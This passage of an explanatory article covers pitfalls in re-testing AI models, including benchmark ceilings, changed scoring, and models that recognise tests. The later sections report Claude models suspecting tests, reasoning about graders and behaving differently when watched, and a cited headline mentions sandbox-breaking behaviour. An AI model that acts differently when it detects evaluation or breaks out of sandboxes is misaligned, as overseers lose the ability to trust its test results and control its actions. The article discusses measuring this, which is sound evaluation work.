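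A large gain can also look small when scores are near a benchmark's maximum. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose by about 8 points, but the share of flaws missed fell by 44%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for new flaws. Mozilla's comparison uses a different older model, but a search for unknown flaws has no fixed maximum score, so it can keep showing gains after a benchmark no longer does.

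Changing how a test is scored can sometimes keep it useful for longer. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model uses measurements of RNA sequences to predict how well other sequences will work and to design new ones. Anthropic used to report the accuracy across all predictions and the score of the best design, but found that accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the score of the median design separated recent models better. Testers who change the scoring also need to rescore the old version of the model, or they can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or only from the scoring.

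### Models that recognise tests

Re-testing also becomes less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose the old version has a true success rate of 40% and the new one 50%, but each succeeds half as often when it detects a test. If the old version detects 20% of the tests and the new one 80%, they will score 36% and 30%, so the testers will report a decline even though the model has become more capable.

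The effect in that example is much stronger than Anthropic has reported. Anthropic described concerning hints in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model recognised tests and reasoned about how graders would judge it, but found only modest effects on its behaviour. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Sonnet 5's internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, which suggests that counting only stated suspicions could miss some cases where a model recognises a test. The effects on behaviour were again modest.

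Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The concern applies most directly to tests of inclinations, such as whether a model follows rules when it thinks nobody is checking. A capability score becomes less reliable only if recognising the test also makes the model refuse, hold back or try harder than usual.

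Testers can record how often each version says it suspects a test, and compare scores on tasks where neither did. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining tasks may be unusually easy or hard. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. If testers did this to both versions and the new one's score rose much more than the old one's, they would have reason to think the ordinary comparison had understated the gain. Outsiders with only API access can't run that check, but they can make their tasks look more like real work, or look for the same ability in records of real use if the company will share them.
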